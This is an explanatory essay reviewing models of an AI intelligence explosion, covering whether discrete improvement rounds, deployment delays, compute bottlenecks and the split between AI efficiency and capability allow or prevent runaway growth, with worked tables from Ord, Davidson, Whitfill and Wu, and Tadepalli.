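The theorem corrects earlier models based on continuous equations, in which each improvement feeds back into research at once. Ord compares the timing of this feedback to the compounding of interest. Compounding daily instead of yearly makes a modest difference to an ordinary savings account, but when growth is super-exponential, the frequency of compounding determines whether a singularity is possible. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026, *When Does Automating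 AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*) found that fully automating software research, with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. If AI improves in rounds, that would require infinitely many rounds in six years.

In Eth and Davidson's explosive toy example, infinitely many doublings of software efficiency fit into 8 months. The twentieth doubling would take about six hours, including any training and testing it needed, but software would already be half a million times more efficient than at the start before it began. The model could therefore stop being accurate long before the twentieth doubling, and the acceleration up to that point could still be enormous.

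### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 Solomonoff described an explosion driven entirely by shorter rounds. Suppose that the speed of computers doubles in two years, and that AI then does the research needed for the next doubling. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so they finish in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

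Solomonoff's model satisfies both of Ord's conditions, so it still reaches a singularity when improvement happens in rounds rather than continuously. Moravec later found that the machines' speed does not need to double each round for this to happen. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and so on, and there is no singularity because their total length grows without limit.

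In practice, building a new generation of chips takes time. Suppose, then, that no doubling can take less than three months.

| Years from the start | Computer speed, no minimum | Computer speed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 10 | – | about 540 million |

The two versions look identical for the first four doublings, which take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles every three months in the version with the minimum, so growth is exponential again, at sixteenfold a year.

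The rate of growth then depends on the minimum length of a round. If it were one week instead of three months, growth would also become exponential, but computers would become about 4.5 quadrillion times faster each year. Any minimum rules out infinite speed, but a short one might still leave people unable to keep up. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely but does not estimate its length.

Ord expects one because different parts of AI development run at very different speeds. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, while designing a better training method takes months. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, in seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model does not change.

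Ord sketches how an intelligence explosion might unfold under these limits. Capability first grows exponentially, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the research, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, though much faster than before, and finally it levels off. It could level off far below the best intelligence that is physically possible, because suitable training data might run out or neural networks might turn out to be a limited design.

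Some of the automation in this sketch has already happened. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as reporting that by August 2026 AI was completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. This figure measures AI's share of the work, and rounds might still take almost as long as before if training runs and safety tests take up most of the time.

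### Later work on delays

Ord pointed out that a fixed delay also prevents a singularity in a continuous equation if the speed of progress depends on capability at an earlier date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) proved a version of this for Jones's equation. In its model, companies need time to deploy an improvement, so today's research workforce depends on the AI of D months ago. The difficulty of finding new ideas, however, depends on the current frontier. Any fixed delay above zero removes the singularity, however large the returns to research, r.

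Progress is still extremely fast with the delay. In the long run, log A is multiplied by r in every period of length D. With r at about 1.39 and a delay D of three months, log A doubles every 6.4 months. An AI industry that had been through 20 doublings of efficiency would go through another 20 in the next 6.4 months, and another 40 in the 6.4 months after that.

Li and colleagues add that their proof does not cover a system with a second feedback channel that works instantly. The conclusion therefore depends on whether fast loops, such as an AI rewriting its scaffold, matter much by themselves. Ord gives a verbal argument, about engineering, that they don't.

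In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) arrived at the same speed limit using a reproduction number, an idea from the study of epidemics. The number compares how much a small improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. More staff or computing power speeds up this growth, but the effects can never multiply by more than the reproduction number in one cycle. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, they can at most double every six months, whatever a company spends. The two limits agree because the reproduction number in Jones's equation is r.

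The main idea, which needs no equations, is that capability is finite on every date if every round takes at least some minimum time and adds a finite amount. *What Improves, Who Drives It (2026)*, a roadmap for research on self-improving AI published in November, makes the related point that larger gains in one generation "do not necessarily shorten the next". It also warns that the cost of validating each new system may rise. If validation also took longer, the rounds could lengthen as AI improved. None of the fixed-delay models includes this possibility.

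Good wrote about machines designing further machines, which happens in rounds. Modellers dropped the rounds when they borrowed a continuous equation from economics, where treating the growth of a whole economy as continuous causes little error. Mathematics was still useful for finding this mistake, which was hard to see without it. Ord found it by asking which features of the equation produced the infinity.

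### What observers could detect

Whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity in the continuous case, and on the length of every future round in the case with rounds. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out such an explosion without strong assumptions about the functional form.

Suppose, for example, that some measure of capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continues, capability follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. The growth is therefore not hyperbolic, though a reader of the economic models might conclude that it is. Even a growth rate that doubled every month, from 10 to 20 to 40 per cent, would not produce a singularity.

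The warning also applies to the estimates of r, since they come from data over a limited range. Ord still counts a value above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, but he adds that rough measurements cannot settle the question if the true value is close to 1. He suggests also tracking how the returns change over time, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. Governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

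Burtsev is similarly cautious about judging from speed alone. Heavy spending can produce rapid progress without self-amplification, and feedback that has only just become self-amplifying may look like ordinary progress.

Li and colleagues calculated how early an observer could recognise an explosion if the functional form were known. They turned the power law into a random process in which each new idea improves AI by the same percentage. Ideas arrive either at a steady rate or at a rate that rises with capability. The observer sees every idea and knows the initial rate and exactly how fast it would rise in an explosion. The table shows when the observer could tell the two cases apart with a 5 per cent chance of error.

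| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100 per cent | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

When the observer decides, most of the time before the singularity is still left if progress consists of many small ideas, but almost none is left if it consists of a few large ones. This doesn't contradict Ord, because the observer starts out knowing both possible formulas and only has to choose between them. If the observer didn't know how strongly the rate might be accelerating, no fixed number of ideas could rule out a very slight acceleration. Real observers also see papers and product releases rather than ideas, and Li and colleagues say their numbers are not forecasts.

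Their model also shows how much chance could affect the date. If each new idea improves AI by 1 per cent, the singularity falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90 per cent of cases. If each idea doubles AI's capability, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months, even though all the parameters are known. Uncertainty about r has an even larger effect. Under one illustrative set of beliefs about r, and assuming that r is above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 7 per cent chance of a wait longer than ten years.

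### Speed without a singularity

Ord acknowledges a weakness in his method, because it sorts growth laws by how they behave as time or capability goes to infinity, and the real process will stop following any such law well before then. He hopes the categories will still be useful, as similar categories often are in computer science, where researchers classify algorithms by their behaviour on ever larger inputs although every real input is finite.

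Two of Ord's examples show how misleading the categories "singular" and "non-singular" could be. He chose them to demonstrate that large gains cannot make up for long rounds. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. This process is not singular, because its rounds take infinitely long in total. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, but the process is singular. The non-singular process would be far more worrying to live through. If both start at A = 1, it passes 10^600 after 25 months, while the singular process reaches about 11 after ten years and about 517 after a century, seven months before it becomes infinite.

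Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less, which does not require capability to approach infinity. Ord argues that danger does not require it either. Suppose capability would follow some curve A(t) with human researchers alone. If automation made everything happen ten times faster, capability would follow A(10t) instead. The curve would keep its shape, so exponential growth would stay exponential, but AI would make a decade of progress every year. Safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

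## Whether limited computing power would stop the acceleration

Even if AI could finish each round of improvement in days and the returns to research, r, were well above 1, AI researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. Nobody can work out from first principles which changes to a language model will help, so researchers train models to find out. If a company had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers would be waiting for machines. They could use the chips more efficiently, but only up to a point. As the easy discoveries ran out, each new one would take more experiments, and progress would slow.

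Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could accept that limited computing power would eventually slow progress. If brilliant researchers got 30 times as much out of the same chips, AI would still change enormously before that happened. A twofold gain would be too small to produce an explosion. The verbal argument is consistent with either gain, so both sides have turned to a formula from economics.

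### A formula with a ceiling

The formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For a factory, Y is output, K is machinery and L is labour. For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or artificial. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much K matters compared with L. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, σ:

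σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If ρ is above 0, σ is above 1 and enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Ho and Whitfill used as their baseline. If ρ is below 0, there is a limit to what labour can do alone.

To find the limit, set K and L to 1 today, so that Y is also 1. Now let L grow while K stays at 1. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves Y = α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, α is 1/2 and the maximum speed-up is

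2^(−1/ρ)

The table shows how many times faster than today software would progress with more labour and the same chips.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 46 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
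| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Changing ρ from −0.4 to −0.1 makes little difference with ten times the labour, but raises the ceiling from about 6 to about 1,000. The dispute is therefore mostly about a small range of ρ just below zero.

### A number borrowed from manufacturing

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett applied this reasoning to AI in early 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They thought a software explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but that this assumption was probably wrong. They noted that, of the software fields they had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental computing power and the fastest software progress, with both growing three- to fourfold a year. They conceded that this coincidence does not show how well computing power and researchers' effort can replace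 each other.

Erdil and Barnett needed a value for σ but knew of no good estimate for AI research. They borrowed one from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7, corresponding to a ρ of roughly −0.4. Erdil and Barnett concluded that a software explosion would "fizzle out" before efficiency had improved tenfold. They called their evidence low in quality and did not rule out that AI research might be unusual, but they treated an explosion as unlikely by default.

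They did not show how they arrived at "tenfold". Putting the production function into Jones's equation gives a similar answer. If labour grows in step with software efficiency and the weights are equal, progress accelerates only while

r > 1 + (L/K)^(−ρ)

At the start, the ratio of labour to computing power (L/K) is 1, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2. The usual threshold is 1, but it is higher here because labour is growing and computing power is not. The threshold rises further as L/K increases. If ρ is −0.4 and r is 3, acceleration stops once efficiency has improved 5.7-fold. Acceleration continues beyond a tenfold improvement only if r is above 3.5, which is higher than most estimates for AI software.

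### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson addresses this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he describes as rough. He considers the objection the best argument against a software explosion but gives several reasons not to rely on the figure from manufacturing.

Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by a million. The candidate values of ρ are almost impossible to tell apart over a twofold range, because doubling labour raises output by 38 per cent if ρ is −0.4 and by 41 per cent if it is 0. With a millionfold increase, the same two values give speed-ups of 5.6 times and 1,000 times. Davidson calls such an extrapolation "truly heroic", and these figures support that description. They reduce confidence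 in any estimated ceiling on the speed-up, but they do not show that the true ceiling is higher.

Davidson has a separate reason to expect a higher value of ρ. Studies over longer periods tend to find values closer to 0, and Jones has suggested this is because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. A factory might need years to do that, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers might need only days or weeks. This seems optimistic if they have to run experiments to learn which ways of working are best.

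Davidson also objects that the economic estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times, which is above the ceiling of 5.7 that the manufacturing figure implies, even though it involves no superhuman ability. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the example shows that the formula is ambiguous about how to count ability. If a brilliant researcher is equivalent to several ordinary ones, brilliance adds to L and cannot raise the ceiling. But if a brilliant researcher learns twice as much from each experiment, the effect is the same as doubling K, which doubles the ceiling.

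Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need experiments, which take less compute as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. Labour and experiments would both grow in step with efficiency. Since output doubles when both inputs do, ρ would no longer matter and the condition for an explosion would return to r > 1.

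This works only if researchers can keep learning from models of a given capability. A sceptic can answer that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, those that use perhaps 1 per cent of a company's computing power. Better algorithms make such experiments more informative but don't let the company run more of them. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though near-frontier experiments became scarcer because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power. That history doesn't settle the question, because the count covers the whole world and the leading companies may have kept up their own experiments by buying chips. The number of researchers also grew during that decade, which could have hidden the effect of a shortage.

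He also expects researchers to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats this as a crux of the debate, since an explosion would be much harder if the most important improvements show their value only in large models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some results from very small training runs, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes innovations that help more at larger scales. These are a reason for pessimism, because a researcher who tests one only at small scale could discard it.

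Finally, Davidson argues that the formula assumes the slowest part of research limits the whole, whereas AI companies have several routes to better AI and need only one that avoids the bottleneck. They might improve scaffolds, for example, or have models generate their own training data. This is reasonable, but a route that avoids the bottleneck can still offer only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs a chip at 50 per cent of its possible efficiency. However many AI researchers work on that code, they can at most double its efficiency. If AI speeds up only some of the necessary parts of training, their model predicts a temporary "growth spurt" that ends when the remaining parts hold back progress.

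### A range based partly on intuition

Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because lower values would have consequences he finds implausible. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could surely speed up software progress by a factor of more than 10, and probably more than 30, without extra chips. A ceiling of 30 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.2. His intuition comes from conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and running smaller ones, which has no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

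These considerations are sensible, but Davidson starts from a plausible maximum speed and works out the ρ that would produce it. The resulting range for ρ is therefore not independent evidence for a high maximum. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum instead.

Converting a speed into a ρ also depends on the assumption of equal weights, which Davidson treats as minor. With the weight of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill gave to computing power, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 7 instead of 32. A ceiling of at least 30 would require a ρ above about −0.12.

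Davidson infers from his range that computing power would probably not limit an explosion until its late stages. He reasons that values between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the table shows the results differing much earlier. With 1,000 times the labour, the speed-up is 10 at one end of the range and 32 at the other. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it now employs, so labour might grow a thousandfold as soon as AI could do the whole job.

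After such a jump, further acceleration would need an r above 2 if ρ is 0, above 3 if it is −0.1 and above 5 if it is −0.2. With a more typical r of 1 or 2, software progress would suddenly become 10 to 32 times faster and then slow down. That could still be dangerous, but it isn't the self-sustaining process that most people mean by an explosion. Davidson's conclusion about the late stages therefore depends heavily on experiments needing less computing power over time, which the table leaves out.

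He gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite any bottleneck, software alone would make training at least 100,000 times more efficient within a year. If software efficiency now triples every year, a gain of that size would take about ten years at the current rate.

### One researcher, or one abacus

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a different problem in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. He described a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as a typical employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. An economist there who assumed a ρ of about −0.4 could conclude that billions of superintelligences would make AI progress only about four times faster than Bob does. That conclusion is absurd, because AI progress in the real world is already far faster than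 Bob could make it.

The formula treats its two inputs symmetrically, so the same argument works in reverse. If today's researchers had only a man with an abacus to do their calculations, the economist using it would conclude that modern chips could speed up progress only about fourfold.

The formula can still fit these examples. Equal weights are wrong for Bob's world, where labour is so scarce that it limits everything and more chips would be almost worthless, but with suitable weights the formula gives enormous returns to hiring Bob some colleagues. So the low ceilings in the table hold only if labour and computing power are in balance today. Greenblatt thinks that would be an astonishing coincidence, because the two have grown at such different rates. He estimates that computing power for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by three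 or four.

If the inputs are in balance now and ρ is −0.4, they must have been far out of balance at the start of that period. Doubling the number of researchers would then have sped up progress by only about 1 per cent, which is hard to believe. Greenblatt inferred that ρ is closer to zero or that the formula has the wrong shape. He found somewhat plausible an alternative formula in which extra computing power always helps but the benefit of extra labour levels off.

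Davidson agreed that this counted strongly against the simple formula. He thought it counted less against a version whose inputs are researchers and near-frontier experiments, because the number of such experiments has changed far less. Companies might also have good evidence that neither input is worthless today, since they pay very high salaries and their researchers keep asking for more chips. But this shows only that the inputs are roughly balanced, and the ceiling depends heavily on their exact weights.

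Greenblatt also pointed out that if chips and researchers were poor substitutes, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on computing power as it became cheaper. That share appears to have grown instead. Company spending can therefore help estimate ρ.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu carried out such an estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per company per year and 27 in total. They assumed that each company bought the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research it wanted to do. The production function then implies

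ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/c) + constant

where w is the wage and c is the price of computing power. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond with about 26 per cent more computing power per employee, σ is about 2.6.

Whitfill and Wu found something close to this, estimating σ at 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6. On this estimate, labour could easily replace computing power, there would be no ceiling, and the condition for an explosion would again be r > 1.

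They then replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, which they defined as research computing power divided by training computing power, times a constant. Efficiency gains don't change this ratio, because they stretch both equally. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would make the inputs perfect complements, so more researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

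The results differ because the price of computing power fell sharply, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In both cases, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. When companies spend a larger share on something that is getting cheaper, they are probably using it to replace other things, but if its price is rising, they probably can't do without it.

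The choice between the two versions depends on whether useful experiments must grow as frontier models do, which Davidson and the sceptics were already debating in prose. Whitfill and Wu give one statistical reason to doubt the higher estimate. If raw computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result so much.

The data in both cases are too weak to support firm conclusions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power. They took a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments in their data never changes, even though they wanted to measure its effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI devoted about 90 per cent of its research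 and development computing power to experiments in 2024 and 10 per cent to final training runs. Different definitions of an experiment may explain part of the gap. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

Whitfill and Wu also tried several variations and described the results as qualitatively similar. Their estimate fell from 2.58 to 1.49 when they used only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. An estimate below 1 implies a ceiling on the speed-up, which would be about 300 times with equal weights.

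### Evidence from 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive and offered no new estimate of σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out computing power for experiments, though it acknowledges that this could be a bottleneck.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides new evidence on Davidson's claim that smarter researchers need fewer experiments. It tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, using eight research tasks such as selecting training data and training small language models. The model being tested proposed each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried it out. Each attempt could use 40 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, and the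 best human attempt at each task was the benchmark.

Each model's score, called its multiplier, measures how much computing power it saved. A model that reaches the expert's result in half the chip time has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. In the production function, this kind of skill multiplies K. If the result carried over to frontier research, it would multiply every ceiling in the table by 2.3, so a ceiling of 5.7 would become about 13.

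The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model as an illustration, the probability of an explosion driven by better research judgement alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call such results "naive extrapolations". Another reason for caution is their finding that the quality of the models' final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months. Models are quickly getting better at reaching a known level of performance with less computing power, but an explosion would require them to keep improving well beyond that level.

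The tasks also favour the models. Each task fits on a single chip and gives fast, clear feedback, so the test can't show whether the same judgement would save computing power in experiments near the frontier. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a fundamentally new component, and neither did the human experts' submissions.

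Two further results test more directly whether labour can substitute for computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which added labour while chip time stayed fixed. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so the extra thinking may have had no effect. They also asked models to predict the score of an experiment before seeing it, since a researcher who can predict a result need not use computing power to get it. They compared the models' accuracy with that of a simple guess, that the score would be the same as last time, and with the best accuracy that random variation allows. The best models had closed about half of the gap between the two. On the current trend, models would close 90 per cent of it by about October 2030.

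Measuring σ directly would require varying labour and computing power separately. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies do this by giving research teams random amounts of each. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers could show whether extra researchers are useless without extra chips, but not much more. To tell a ρ of −0.4 from a ρ of 0, managers would have to distinguish a 38 per cent gain from a 41 per cent gain when only the number of researchers doubles. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using AI labour in place of human labour in the experiment. A company could then increase research labour a thousandfold on the same chips, and the same two values of ρ would predict 4.9-fold and 32-fold speed-ups.

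## More copies of an AI versus more capable AI

The models so far have treated research labour as a single quantity. Jones's equation adds all researchers together as L, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research centre GovAI points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

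Models of AI improving AI inherited the assumption that enough copies of a weak AI equal a strong one. As one way to calibrate their own model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate from dated evidence that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, is worth 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that rate, 11 to 120 copies of the older model would equal one copy of the newer, whatever the research required. Cunningham and colleagues admit that nobody understands the relationship between capability and number of copies well.

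The student example shows that something is wrong with the equation, but not whether correcting it makes an intelligence explosion more or less likely. Tadepalli built a new model to find out.

### Research as many tasks

The model divides AI research into many tasks. People can do all of them, but AI can do only a share α, which Tadepalli calls its capability. Efficiency, ν, is the amount of work that one unit of computing power does on the tasks AI can do. If a company has a fixed stock Z of chips for running AI researchers, its supply of AI labour is X = νZ, measured in equivalent human researchers. For example, software that runs the same AI on half the chips raises ν, while developing an AI that can debug training runs, when earlier ones couldn't, raises α.

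The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so extra work on some cannot fully make up for neglecting others. A company with L human researchers gets the most research done by using AI on the tasks it can do and people on the rest. Its research output is then

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This has the same form as the production function in the debate about computing power, but the scarce input is now human labour, and the weights shift towards AI as α rises. The formula holds while α is at most X/(L + X). Above that level, AI labour is spread so thinly that people produce more by helping with the automated tasks, and output is L + X.

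Output therefore has two limits. It can never exceed L + X, and even with unlimited AI labour it can never exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The table shows research output as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone, with σ at 0.61, the paper's main value.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
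| 50 per cent | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90 per cent | 11 | 207 | 363 | 367 |
| 99 per cent | 11 | 959 | 92,000 | 134,000 |

If AI can do half of the tasks, no number of copies can speed up research more than 5.9-fold. But making AI more capable can also achieve almost nothing without more copies. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent barely speeds up research, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks.

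### Two conditions for an explosion

To turn this into a model of growth, Tadepalli puts R in place of L in Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the general level of AI technology, and it raises both efficiency and capability:

ν = cA^η and 1 − α = A^(−μ)

Each doubling of A multiplies the supply of AI labour by 2^η. It also divides the share of tasks that only people can do by 2^μ, which raises the limit set by those tasks by a factor of 2^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research output rises at the slower of these two rates. As before, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find, so growth keeps accelerating only if both of the following hold:

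- **Efficiency:** λη > β. Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the supply of AI labour.
- **Capability:** λμ/(1 − σ) > β. Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the limit set by human-only tasks.

Dividing these by β gives two returns, r_E = λη/β for efficiency and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) for capability, and both must exceed 1. If A simply measures efficiency, η is 1 and r_E equals the returns to research, r.

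Suppose that r_E is 2 and r_C is 0.8. In the new model, AI labour becomes abundant, but growth slows because tasks that only people can do increasingly hold up research. Economists call this a Baumol effect. A modeller who knew only r_E would instead predict an explosion. If the two values are swapped, AI learns to do nearly everything, but its workforce grows too slowly to keep up with the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

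Capability is not the only thing that matters in the model, though the example of the students might suggest it is. Nor does an explosion require AI to do every task. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth, and Eth and Davidson assumed it from the start. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always need people, but A can still reach infinity at a finite date if the share of such tasks shrinks fast enough.

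### Measuring the two returns

Nobody can measure η or μ directly, because the level of AI technology has no natural unit. Tadepalli avoids this problem as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI, by dividing one growth rate by another. The denominator for both returns is the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, which is 0.86 as a continuous annual rate, or a factor of about 2.4 a year.

The numerator for efficiency should be the rate at which the computing power needed to run a given task falls, since this determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate of that rate, based on the prices of open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and the other half to three estimates of training efficiency. The weighted average is 0.92, which gives efficiency returns of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. If Tadepalli had weighted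 all four estimates equally, the returns would have been 0.92, below the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers the share of research work that AI can do from time horizons, assuming that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, recorded how long skilled people took to complete software and research tasks. To estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, Tadepalli fits a Pareto distribution to the longest of these tasks, so that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), and estimates k at 1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work, whatever the current horizon.

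The capability returns follow in five steps:

1. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous rate of 1.93 a year.
2. Better software accounts for 46 per cent of this, or 0.88. Larger training runs account for the rest.
3. Multiplying by k shows that the share of human-only work shrinks at a rate of 1.16.
4. Dividing by 1 − σ, which is 0.39, shows that the limit set by this work rises at a rate of 2.97.
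5. Dividing by the growth of research staff gives 3.45.

At that rate, each doubling of research raises the limit about elevenfold, though a twofold rise would be enough. Efficiency rises 2.1-fold with each doubling, which is only just enough.

Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The 95 per cent intervals were 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, so either could fall below the threshold of 1. Capability returns exceeded 1 in 85 per cent of draws, efficiency returns in 56 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. The ranges for k and σ extend further below the main values than above them, and the median capability return was only 2.01, compared with the earlier figure of 3.45.

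### Which uncertainty matters most

A result of 49 per cent is too close to even to favour either outcome. Tadepalli adds that the figure is "not the probability" of an explosion, because someone else could reasonably choose different ranges. The paper puts more weight on a calculation of how much each input contributes to the uncertainty.

Each draw either produces an explosion or does not, so if a proportion p of draws produce one, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is a half. Suppose researchers learned the true rate of efficiency progress. If it fell in the slowest fifth of draws, no uncertainty would remain, because none of those draws produced an explosion. In the fastest fifth, 85 per cent did, which would leave about half of the original variance. Averaging the remaining variance over all possible rates shows how much researchers could expect to remove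 by learning the true rate.

| Input | Share of the uncertainty that learning it would remove |
|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 45 per cent |
| Growth of research staff | 11 per cent |
| Spread of task lengths, k | 2 per cent |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 2 per cent |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 1 per cent |
| Growth of time horizons | less than 1 per cent |

Learning all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. The remaining 31 per cent comes from combinations of the efficiency rate and the other inputs, and would disappear only if researchers knew both.

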